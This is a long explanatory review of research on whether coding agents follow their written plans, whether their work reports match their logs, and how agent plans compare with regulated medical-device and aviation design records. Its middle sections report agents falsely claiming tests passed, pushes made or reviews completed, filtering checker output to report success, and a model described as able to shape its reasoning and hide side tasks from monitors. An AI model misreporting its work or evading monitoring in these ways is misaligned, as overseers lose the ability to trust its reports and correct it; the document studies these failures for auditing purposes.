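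The starting contrast is also hard to interpret. The two histories differ in length, in the position of every later word and in the structure of the conversation, as well as in the plan's content, and any of these differences can alter a hidden state. Mehta and Datta note that such effects may add up or cancel out, so the contrast doesn't even give an upper limit on the influence of the plan's content. They tried deleting the reasoning from the second history so that this history could not repeat the plan. The histories then differed even before the plan existed, so any such edit has to apply to both.

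The contrast doesn't always fade. In Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before acting, it grew during the run and reached about 0.13 by the last actions measured. That comparison covers only 15 tasks, and the runs were longer, so it doesn't establish that reasoning models retain plans better.

Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when the plan actually disappears. On long jobs a harness may have to drop old messages because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Llama-3.1-70B made 150 attempts at household tasks under each of several policies for which messages to keep. It succeeded in 56.7% of attempts with the full history, but in only 22.0% when the harness kept just the standing instructions and the four latest messages. Keeping the plan as well didn't help, with success at 20.7%.

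This is probably because a plan is of little use to an agent that can't see which steps it has completed. The result doesn't show that the plan was unimportant when the full history was available, because the harness dropped old observations and actions along with the plan. The policies also kept different amounts of text, and the researchers could not calculate margins of error because they no longer have the results for each task. The difference between keeping the plan and dropping it was two runs out of 150. In a separate test on 30 tasks, repeatedly putting the plan back into the prompt changed the number of solved tasks by at most one, whereas Liu and colleagues' reminders had helped all four of their models on software issues.

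### What happens when researchers edit the reasoning

Researchers have studied the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for longer than they have studied plans. Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted hints in questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned them, and Anthropic ran a similar test with six kinds of hint in 2025. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that models frequently based their answers on the hint without mentioning it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) instead inserted mistakes into the reasoning or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), models differed widely in how much they depended on their reasoning, and larger, more capable models seemed to depend on it less.

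A hint test mainly detects what the written reasoning leaves out. The reasoning could have contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint, much as a plan can guide an agent without listing everything that influenced it. Editing the reasoning tests more directly whether the answer depends on it, though those results also need careful interpretation.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reversed the first reasoning step of an agent built on GPT-4o and let the agent continue from there. The final answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but for only 20% of mathematics questions. In one case the altered step denied that humans cause climate change, and the agent still gave almost its original answer. Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning is mostly "theater". But the agent wrote new steps after the altered one, and Khanzadeh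 notes that it often noticed and corrected the contradiction. An agent that writes down a correction and then acts on it may be relying heavily on its reasoning. The percentages are also rough, because the paper describes the sample as 500 queries in one place and 30 reasoning traces in another.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by editing the last thing the model wrote before its answer, in tasks where that text fully determines the right answer. When grading a chemistry exam, for instance, a model first marks each item on a checklist as true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. In one example, the model marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one item to false, the model correctly changed the grade to 6.

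One study tested 12 open-weight models on exam grading, fact-checking, checking statements against tables and predicting the output of short programs. It first counted how often a model's answer followed from its own intermediate text, and then how often the model's answer also followed from that text after it was edited. On three of the four tasks, the rate was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average when the edited text was included. Models whose answers had followed from the original text often kept those answers after the text was edited.

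The most striking failures came in the program task, where the model lists the value of each variable line by line before giving the output. Suppose a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. With an input of 3, the intermediate value is 4 and the output is 8. If a researcher changes the 4 in the list to 7, a model that relies on the list should answer 14, while one that works from the program will still answer 8. Qwen3-235B, the largest model, was consistent with its own list in 74% of cases, but remained consistent after the edit in only 16%. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B, a smaller model, were 60% and 43%. The larger model probably did worse after the edit because it could work out the output without the list.

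The failures nearly disappeared when the model passed its checklist or list of values to a tool that calculated the answer for it. In most combinations of model and task, the gap shrank to under 3 points. Somov and colleagues think much of the original gap came from trouble with the calculation, although they accept that strong models bypassed the list when predicting programs' output. The tool ensured that the text determined the answer, much as a harness can ensure that steps run in the planned order, so its success doesn't show that models had learned to rely on what they wrote.

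Telling the model more firmly to follow the edited text had little consistent effect. Models also followed edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that fixed one. If agents treat plans the same way, a user who repairs a bad plan before approving it may have less influence than expected. However, the fixes only applied to cases the model had originally got wrong, and those cases may have been harder.

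Text edits have another weakness. The model can see them, so it may change its answer because it rereads the altered words, even if its original words had little to do with the original answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, therefore changed the model's internal activity and left the text alone. In their puzzles, the model had to follow a chain of made-up facts for two to six steps, writing down the name it found at each step. The researchers ran a second version of the puzzle in which one step led to a different name. They copied the model's internal activations for that name into the original run, at the point where the model had written the original name. If the step mattered, the final answer should switch to a specific name they had worked out beforehand.

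In Qwen3-4B, copying activations switched the answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the same activations were copied to a random position. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.8%, falling from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step ones. The usual test, editing the visible text, gave a more favourable 88.2% for Qwen3-4B on the same puzzles. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating scores from text edits as upper bounds. Part of the difference could be due to their method, since even copying activations to alter the underlying fact switched only 83% of answers. Their objection to text edits also has less force for plans, because an agent is supposed to reread its plan and act on it.

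### From one answer to a long task

In most of these studies, the model reads the edited text and answers almost immediately. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions after writing its plan, with new tool output after each one. If a different plan changes the second action, the agent will soon be looking at different files, and its tenth action may differ for that reason alone. Rerunning the whole task therefore measures the plan's total effect, including the effects of early choices on later ones. To isolate the plan's effect on the tenth action, a researcher would have to replay the first nine and change only the plan. Researchers can still use the method of changing the text and watching the next action on such tasks, but they can't assume the percentages from short puzzles apply.

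*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) uses a task closer to agent work. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had to move unlocked files into an archive without touching locked ones. The system occasionally announced that a file's lock had switched, but not whether the file was now locked, so the model had to work that out from the history. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was about 2%. Over eight turns, deleting its reasoning from earlier turns made almost no difference, as long as it reasoned again at each turn. Over sixteen turns, keeping all the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

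Earlier notes could also do harm. In 75 cases, the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later event locked it. Acting without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when its notes were still in the prompt and in 10 when they were not. With fresh reasoning and the notes in the prompt, it still moved the file in 21 cases. A plan can go out of date in the same way, because it records what the agent believed before it did the work. An agent that follows its plan closely may just be failing to notice that something has changed.

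Mouseli and Moayedi then built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and gave the model the reasoning it had written for the other history in the pair. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the reasoning it had written for the locked version, but it did so in 43 of 114 pairs when given its reasoning for the unlocked version. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the same swap, although swaps had little effect on it in a further test where the lock had switched since the start. The reasoning written just before an action can therefore override the evidence in the prompt, which makes it a better guide to that action than a plan written many steps earlier, at least in these small models.

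The swap doesn't show that the stated reasons were the real ones. When the researchers changed only the statements about whether the file was locked, the action changed in just one pair. The model seems to have followed the conclusion about what to do more than the fact given to support it. A plan could likewise cause the pump agent to shorten the alarm delay even if its explanation of where the new value came from is false.

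That account can also be tested. In the pump example, a researcher could change the number in the old code comment, leave the product requirements unchanged, and rerun the agent from the start. If the delay changes to match the comment while the plan still cites the requirements, the stated reason is false. Swapping finished plans would not reveal this, because the agent chooses the value before it finishes the plan.

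### When a model needs to write things down

Many of the tests behind the more pessimistic findings used questions that a model can answer without writing anything, so it is unsurprising that the writing made little difference. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, who found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Khanzadeh's results fit this, since reversing a step rarely changed answers about well-known facts but usually changed answers in mathematics. Mouseli and Moayedi's results fit it too. Their agent had to combine several events to work out which files were locked, and it did better when it wrote out its reasoning but not when that reasoning was replaced with an equal length of dots.

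Difficulty alone doesn't make reasoning faithful. Qwen3-1.7B's written steps mattered less as the puzzles got longer, perhaps because the model could no longer cope with them. And where one model has to write out its steps, a stronger one may not need to. Anthropic's decision to stop supplying task lists to its newer models by default, on the grounds that they keep track of the work anyway, suggests that stronger models are already coming to need written plans less. For a one-line change to an alarm delay, a strong model probably doesn't need a plan. An agent is much more likely to rely on its plan when it has to restart a long job from a document like OpenAI's ExecPlan with no memory of the earlier work, because it then has few other ways to learn what it had decided.

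The evidence is thinner for the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes the underlying model as among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". A model that can control its reasoning text won't necessarily use it to mislead, but orderly, plausible reasoning from such a model is less reassuring than it would be from a model without that ability.

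Outside researchers can edit the plan of a closed model like this one, because the plan is ordinary text in the prompt, but they generally can't copy the model's activations or replace its private reasoning halfway through an answer. Li and colleagues edited plans this way with closed models from OpenAI and Google. An auditor could do the same with a coding agent if the team had kept the original files and settings and could pay for enough repeat runs.

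## Do agents' reports match what they did?

Few teams will rerun an agent to learn whether it relied on its plan. Most will read what the agent wrote about its work afterwards, and some of that may be in the plan itself. An agent is reporting on its work when it marks a step "completed" or rewrites its plan at the end to fit what it built. How far to trust a finished plan therefore depends partly on how accurate agents' reports are.

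### Scoring the three records

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, from a public collection called SWE-chat. The developers were working on their own projects and had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of the sessions.

Prose and tool calls are hard to compare directly, so the researchers sorted planned steps, tool calls and reported claims into six types of action: read, write, execute, network, orchestrate (such as updating a task list) and other. A program classified the tool calls. For the plans and reports, a language model first listed the planned steps and claims, and a program then classified each one by its wording.

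Let P, L and R be the resulting sequences of types for the plan, the log and the report. LCS(X, Y) is the length of the longest sequence of types that occurs in both X and Y in the same order, with gaps allowed.

- *Divergence* = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|. It is 0 when the log contains every planned type in the planned order.
- *Omission* = 1 − (logged actions that match a claim in the report) ÷ |L|. Each claim can match at most one action.
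- *Repair* = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|. It is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log.

The pump agent's records look like this:

| Record | Sequence of types |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, write, execute, write |
| Log | read, write, read, write, execute |
| Report | execute, write, execute, write |

The plan and the log share four action types in order (read, write, write, execute), so divergence is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Only one claim in the report, that the agent fixed the delay, matches a logged action, so omission is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The report shares three action types in order with the plan (write, execute, write) and two with the log (write, execute), so repair is 3/4 − 2/4 = +0.25.

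A divergence of 0.2 understates how far this agent departed from its plan. Running one test counts as the planned run of all tests, because both are "execute". Editing the delay counts as writing the planned failing test, because both are "write". The untouched risk file counts only as one missing write, so divergence would have been 0 if the agent had made any other write after running its test, even correcting a typo in a comment. Measured against the plan's own five steps, divergence would be 0.6, because the agent carried out only two of them in order.

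### How much the reports left out

In the 2,646 sessions with both a usable plan and a log, divergence averaged 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Both figures are rough. The step types are so broad that a skipped test run can go undetected if the agent ran any other command, which makes agents look more faithful than they were. But the model that listed the planned steps also included some that were not in the agent's text (33 of the 171 that the researchers checked by hand). These count as abandoned if nothing in the log matches them, which makes agents look less faithful. The researchers also pooled task lists with prose plans, although the two agreed only weakly (F1 of 0.275).

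Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The odds ratio was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.35, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

The average report mentioned about 9% of the agent's actions (mean omission was 0.906 across 5,115 sessions). Much of this is because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match at most one action, so "updated all twelve handlers" gets credit for one edit even if it accurately describes twelve. With four claims and 59 actions, the lowest possible omission is 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. The actual median was 0.949, or about three actions matched out of 59. The 9% figure is therefore good evidence that reports are short, but not that agents conceal what they did.

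The researchers also gave a model each report without the log and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. Its lists scored an average of 0.202, on a scale from 0 to 1, when compared with the logs. So even an accurate report may be of little use for reconstructing the process.

The number of actions a report omits matters less than which ones they are. In the pump report, the agent doesn't mention that it wrote its test after the edit, and the phrase "reproduced the bug" implies that the test came first.

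Incomplete reports also do little to help a reviewer identify bad sessions. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code.

### Do reports drift back towards the plan?

Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, agents did not generally describe the plan instead of the work. Repair had a median of 0 and was positive in 38.7% of sessions. But it rose steeply with divergence (slope 0.771), so predicted repair was 0.77 higher in a session that followed none of its plan than in one that followed all of it. Describing the plan instead of the work would make reports least reliable in the sessions where an auditor needs them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back towards the plan when agents abandon it. They connect this with Lucy Suchman's argument that people largely reconstruct the appearance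 of following a plan afterwards.

Part of this relationship is built into the measures, because both use the log. When divergence is 0, the log contains the whole plan in order, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and repair can't be positive. The researchers took the negative median repair in these sessions as a sign that such reports track the work, but the formulas rule out a positive median whatever the agents wrote.

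The same reasoning gives a ceiling for every other session. Let d be the number of planned steps left out of the longest match between the plan and the log, so that d = Divergence × |P|. Now take the longest series that the report shares with the plan. At most d of its steps are among those left out, and the rest also occur in the log in the same order. LCS(R, L) is therefore at least LCS(R, P) − d, which means that

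Repair ≤ Divergence × |P| ÷ |R|.

For the pump, the ceiling is 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.25, which is the agent's score. The median plan in the study had six steps, and the median report had four claims. With those lengths, repair can't exceed 0.25 if one step is missing from the match, but it can reach its maximum of 1 if four are missing. So some upward trend is likely even if agents never look back at their plans when they write reports.

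In the typo example, the one extra write would lower both the pump's divergence, from 0.2 to 0, and its repair, from 0.25 to 0, without changing a word of the plan or the report. Both scores will tend to be higher when a log happens to lack a common type of action.

The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, and the slope barely changed, falling to 0.731, so long plans or short reports are unlikely to explain the result. Controlling for length doesn't address the shared log, because two logs of the same length can contain very different mixes of actions. A better control would be to pair each plan and log with a report of similar length and mix of types from another session, then recalculate the slope. Any slope that remained would come from the measures, and only the excess over that in the original slope would be evidence of how agents write. The drift may well be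 real, since an agent often has its plan in view when it writes the report, but this study doesn't establish how large it is.

### Claims with nothing behind them

The clearest evidence against the reports comes from claims the researchers checked by hand. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass," but it had never started a test runner. Its log contained twelve actions, and the only commands among them were text searches through test files. Another agent reported pushing its changes to the remote repository, but its log ended with a status check and contained no push. A third reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), but its log contained no command that would do so.

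Counting such claims proved harder than finding them. Rules could match about 45% of claims to the log, mostly by file name or command, and a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, decided nearly all the rest. To test the judge, the researchers took 99 of its verdicts and coded the same claims by hand without seeing what it had decided:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coding: supported | 29 | 7 |
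| Hand coding: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge and the hand coding agreed on 55 of 99 claims (kappa 0.185). Most of the judge's errors favoured the agent, since it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the hand coding rejected. The judge comes from the same model family as most of the agents in the collection, which may have contributed to its leniency. In the pump example, a judge this lenient might accept "all tests pass" because the agent ran one test, which would lower omission from 0.8 to 0.6.

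Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the overall rate of unsupported claims, 35.3%, although they call it a lower bound. It is best read as a lower bound on the share of claims with no supporting action in the log, which may be more common than false claims.

A study of the same collection using human annotation suggests as much. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the session's records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%). If 35.3% of all claims were unfaithful and a typical report made four, about 82% of reports would contain at least one, assuming claims failed independently. Unfaithful claims probably cluster in the same reports, which would lower that figure, but the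 two studies also used different standards. Yang and colleagues called a claim unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or it clearly went beyond them. A missing test alone was not enough, and they set aside claims that the records couldn't settle.

The researchers also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to a different branch from the one the pull request tracked. Another ran a program that checks code for errors, kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean". Those lines showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

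A reviewer who looked for a push or a check in these logs would find one. This makes overstated claims harder to catch than the missing test runner, because the reviewer has to ask what the action covered and where its result went. The pump agent's "all tests pass" is a claim of this sort, with one real test behind it. (Yang and colleagues also built a detector that has to cite evidence for each verdict, and it did far better than the lenient judge, on a different set of claims.)

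Users sometimes notice when agents misreport their work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. It found 16,118 such episodes, and 22.6% of them involved the agent misreporting its own work, typically by announcing success too early. This figure is a share of those episodes, not of sessions, and it excludes any false report that the developer believed.

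Misreporting's share of problem episodes rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of such episodes fell. This doesn't necessarily mean agents misreported more often, because other problems may have declined faster. Among problems of any kind that the conversation showed being resolved, agents resolved only 3% unprompted, so a false "completed" will probably stay in the plan unless someone questions it.

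These three studies don't confirm one another independently. Tang and colleagues included 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues found their admitted cases by starting from Tang's annotations.

### Descriptions of code changes

Pull-request descriptions are the reports projects are most likely to keep, and large studies of them seem much more reassuring. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. Only 406, or 1.7%, scored badly enough to count as clear mismatches. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

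The score misses many mismatches. In a sample of 600 pull requests that the researchers labelled by hand, it caught 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches. If those rates held across all the pull requests, the true number of mismatches would be around 550, or 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the sample to cover the whole range of scores, but mismatches would still be uncommon.

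In the paper, 45.4% of mismatches were "phantom changes", where the description included changes that weren't in the code. That is about 196 of the 432 pull requests that annotators had already found to be partly or wholly mismatched, so it doesn't mean that agents invent changes in nearly half of their descriptions. Some phantom changes may be plans that the agent never carried out, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for leftover phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

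Two other studies found that agents describe their changes about as well as people do. One of them, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), used a language model to measure how similar in meaning each description was to its code. The average was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. However, the study included only merged pull requests, which excludes most of the worst descriptions. In Gong's study, projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions clearly didn't match the code, compared with 80.0% of the rest. The scores are also hard to interpret, because even the least similar agent description scored 0.72, and a description can be about the right code and still contain a false sentence.

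Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents scored slightly higher than people on messages for individual commits (0.72 against 0.68) and slightly lower on descriptions of whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88). But the pull request scores measure how well the descriptions match the commit messages, not the code. If an agent wrote both, their agreement is weak evidence of what the agent did, for the same reason as with the pump agent's plan and report.

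All three studies used the same dataset, AIDev, and none used logs. Their results are compatible with 37% of reports containing an unfaithful claim, because they measured whether a description broadly fits the change, while Yang's annotators checked whether every claim was accurate. A description with one unfaithful sentence could still broadly fit. Many claims about process also can't be checked from the final code. The pump's final code shows a new test and a new delay, but not which came first or whether the agent ran the other tests.

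### Tests of newer models

In real sessions, it is often unclear what the agent should have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* by asking agents to review a fixed set of files and say how they had scoped the review. They planted defects in the files and tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results.

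Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A language-model judge then read what each agent had delivered, along with a list of the files the agent had and hadn't opened. The judge found that agents claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, didn't disclose the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

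These rates don't apply to coding in general. The researchers tested only five scenarios and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. But the results show that the problem persists in recent models, and that more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

Developers of these models now test for the same thing. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (safety reports for new models) for Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours found in coding work. Anthropic acknowledges in the Claude Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subagents (agents it delegates work to) without verifying them. A report may therefore repeat a subagent's error, and checking only the main agent's actions won't always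 reveal it.

Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports from the Fable 5 card that the model wrote dishonest summaries of code work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the file reviews, Fable 5 falsely claimed complete coverage in 39 of 100 runs. Both figures can be right because the two tests used different tasks, but a buyer who saw only the first would badly underestimate how often the model made false claims in the second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its own tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

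Newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed standing instructions to assert things it knew to be false. The test didn't cover work reports, but a harness also gives its agent standing instructions, which could affect what the agent reports.

Reports of failure seem to deserve more trust than reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents were asked to build or improve other agents, and the researchers compared their final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. In one, the agent said that its web-research tool was validated and that every citation resolved, one round after it had received feedback that no citations matched. Another 21 reports admitted that the work was unfinished or had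 failed, and the records contradicted none of them. The numbers are small, but training that rewards agents for appearing to finish could explain the pattern. Smyth and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but did not test it. If the pump agent had left the risk file unticked in its plan, a reviewer could probably have believed it, but would still need to check a tick against the log.

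## What must a design record show in regulated software, and does an agent's plan show it?

Makers of medical devices and aircraft must keep records of how they developed their software, and regulators specify what those records must contain. A ticked step in a plan wouldn't satisfy them. Regulators wrote the rules for readers who weren't there when the work was done, so the rules are a good standard for judging an agent's plan.

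### What the design history file had to prove

For nearly thirty years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required manufacturers to keep a design history file for each type of device. Under *Design controls*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the file had to hold or point to records showing that the manufacturer had followed its approved design plan and the rest of the regulation. The plan was essential for this, but it couldn't supply the proof. The manufacturer also needed records of the work to compare with it:

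- *Design inputs*, the requirements for the device. A designated person had to approve them with a signature and a date.
- *Design outputs*, such as specifications and code, in a form that a reader could compare with the inputs.
- *Design reviews*, with at least one reviewer who had no direct responsibility for the stage under review.
- *Verification*, which confirms that the outputs meet the inputs. The record had to give the method, the date and the people who did it.
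- *Validation*, which confirms that the device meets users' needs, using production units in real or simulated conditions.
- *Design changes*, which the manufacturer had to document, check and approve before implementing them.

The design plan was much less detailed than an agent's plan. It described the development activities and who was responsible for them, and the manufacturer had to review, update and approve it as the design evolved. The manufacturer could change course if someone approved the change and the records showed it.

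The regulation didn't require developers to write a failing test before fixing a bug, so a sound test written after the edit could still help verify that the pump's new delay meets its requirement. But if the manufacturer had approved the agent's five steps as its design plan, the file would have had to show either that the agent carried them out or that someone approved a change. A manufacturer that files agent plans as approved design plans commits itself to many small steps that it must then check.

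In its guidance on these rules, the FDA (1997) argued that the file mainly benefits the manufacturer. It described a feeding pump that behaved erratically, apparently because of its software. The contractor who wrote the software had delivered only a memory chip to copy, then left after a dispute. The manufacturer had no source code and no practical way to maintain the product. The pump ended in a mandatory recall, and all known units were destroyed. The FDA also warned that designers can forget within weeks why they made a decision. An agent loses those reasons sooner, because a new session starts with only the files and instructions it receives. A plan that records the reasons could help, if they are true.

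The FDA did not require manufacturers to keep the whole design history in one place. Engineers' notebooks, emails and quality plans could stay where they were as long as the manufacturer could find them. A session log stored outside the project could therefore have been part of the history, and the plan did not have to contain all the evidence.

### What replaced it in 2026

FDA's final rule, *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), dropped the term "design history file" and adopted ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device manufacturers. The standard's equivalent is the *design and development file*. Clause 7.3.10 requires this file to contain or reference the records that establish compliance with the design requirements, including the design plan and procedures. The new Quality Management System Regulation took effect on 2 February 2026,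 according to FDA's FAQ page, *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026).

The FDA regards the old and new requirements as substantially similar and doesn't expect manufacturers to relabel old files. At a town hall shortly before the change, a speaker described the file as evidence that design activities were "planned, executed, reviewed, and controlled" (*Quality Management System Regulation*, 2026). An agent's plan is mainly evidence that the activities were planned.

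Independent review has become a less explicit safeguard, since ISO 13485 doesn't expressly require an independent person at each design review. The FDA still expects reviewers who can provide meaningful oversight. The 1997 guidance explained that independence matters because people too close to a design may overlook its errors. A second agent running on the same model might have a similar weakness, since it could share the first agent's tendencies and miss the same errors.

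The 2024 rule also explains that "approved" in ISO 13485 means the document has a signature and a date. Electronic signatures are acceptable if they meet the FDA's requirements. A click on "approve" in a coding agent's plan mode might form part of such an approval if the harness recorded who clicked and the exact text they approved. A name alone may not be enough. In a warning letter reposted by Ofni Systems, the FDA faulted a manufacturer whose documents had the approver's name and a date but no signature.

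ISO standards also distinguish records from other documents. Records state results or provide evidence of activities performed. A plan written before the work is a document that the manufacturer has to control, while the log is much closer to a record. A finished plan full of ticks and test results mixes instructions with evidence, and a reader has to separate them.

### Trace links

A regulated file also has to connect its parts. The usual device is a trace link, a recorded connection between two items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. For the pump, one chain of links might run as follows:

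1. *Requirement:* the alarm must sound within ten seconds of a blockage in the tube.
2. *Design:* the alarm module starts a timer when the pressure sensor detects a blockage.
3. *Code:* a particular line sets the delay.
4. *Test:* a simulated blockage triggers the alarm, and the test measures how long it took.
5. *Risk control:* the risk file relies on this alarm to protect patients from an interrupted infusion, and cites the test result as evidence that it works.

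IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, requires links of this kind. It sorts software into classes A, B and C by the worst harm the software could contribute to, and higher classes need more documentation, as Jama Software's *What Is IEC 62304?* explains. According to OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents*, manufacturers must derive software requirements from system requirements for every class. For classes B and C, the software requirements must also include risk control measures. Other duties for those two classes include verifying the risk controls and documenting traceability from a hazardous situation through the software involved, the possible cause and the risk control to the evidence that the control works.

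*Assessing Support for Industry Standards in Reference Medical Software Architectures* (2021) identified 127 quality requirements in IEC 62304. It quotes one that requires manufacturers of software in all three classes to evaluate and approve requests to change released software. If hospitals already use the pump, someone has to approve the request to change the delay, whatever the agent's plan contains.

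In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software meets its certification requirements, according to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*. Jama Software's *Live Traceability™ for Airborne Systems Development* describes how developers link system requirements to high-level software requirements, and those to low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They also link the low-level requirements to the source code, and both levels of software requirement to test cases.

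Links have to run in both directions because each direction exposes a different mistake. A reviewer who traces forwards from the requirements can find those that nobody implemented or tested, and one who traces backwards from the code can find functions that no requirement calls for. NASA's traceability rule, *SWE-052*, calls items with no source "orphans", and the team has to decide whether each one is necessary and, if it is, add the missing requirement. The FDA's 1997 guidance also recommends the backward check for finding hidden assumptions, and AFuzion's *DO-178 & DO-254 Traceability* notes that links which run only forwards can't isolate unused code.

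Suppose again that the pump agent had lowered the alarm's volume while correcting the delay. A reviewer who started from the request would find the new delay and its test, and might stop there without noticing the volume change. Checking each changed line against the request would expose it, because the request doesn't account for that edit. An agent's plan mostly supports the forward check, from request to code, because it lists what the agent meant to do.

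Links can also go out of date. If the pump's makers cut the limit from ten seconds to five, the code and the test may both be wrong, though all the links are still in place. *Traceability Requirements*, from the software tool jamb, describes a check that marks a link as "suspect" if the item at its start has changed since the link was created. Software can detect that a requirement changed after the test did, but deciding whether the test still checks the right thing takes more judgement.

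### Whether each record can be trusted

Even complete records are of little use if nobody can tell who wrote them or when. Under FDA guidance for drug manufacturers, data should therefore be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original (or a true copy) and accurate (ALCOA). The device regulation doesn't use that list, but ISO 13485 has related requirements that records remain legible and easy to identify and retrieve, and that changes to them remain identifiable.

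An agent's plan is usually legible, but the other four qualities depend on how the team kept it:

- *Attributable* means that a reader can tell who produced the record. As Abubakar and colleagues found, a commit that credits an agent may not show whether the agent wrote the plan or only the code.
- *Contemporaneous* can be true of only part of a plan, for example if the agent wrote the steps before the first edit but filled in the ticks from memory at the end.
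- *Original* means the first capture of the information, or a faithful copy. A plan that the agent has revised throughout to match its new course is no longer the original, and most of the plan files in public projects have only one saved version.
- *Accurate* is the hardest to judge from the plan alone, because a "completed" entry can be as wrong as any other claim in an agent's report.

A separate regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, requires an audit trail for electronic records that FDA rules mandate. The trail must be a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped history of when people create, change or delete records, and a change must not hide the earlier content. The timestamps in an ExecPlan would be weak evidence because the model writes them. A harness can take the time from the computer's clock instead, but a log that anyone with access to the machine can edit isn't secure, which is one reason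 to sign logs.

These demands apply to an agent's plan only when the manufacturer relies on it as one of the required records. If the manufacturer keeps those records elsewhere, a developer can use a plan to steer an agent and then throw it away.

### An agent's plan, element by element

The table compares a typical plan file with the main elements of a design record. The third column lists what a harness could record with suitable settings, which is more than many harnesses record now. The verification row uses the pump as its example.

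| Element | Typical plan file | What the harness could supply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | At most, the names on a commit | Which text the model wrote, and which the user edited | A person who answers for the content |
| Approver | Usually nothing | The account that approved the plan, and the exact text | A valid signature, from someone with authority to approve |
| Date | The commit date, or dates that the model typed | The clock time of each draft, approval and edit | Protection against later alteration |
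| Inputs | The task, usually in the model's words | The user's original request and the files the agent read | Approved requirements |
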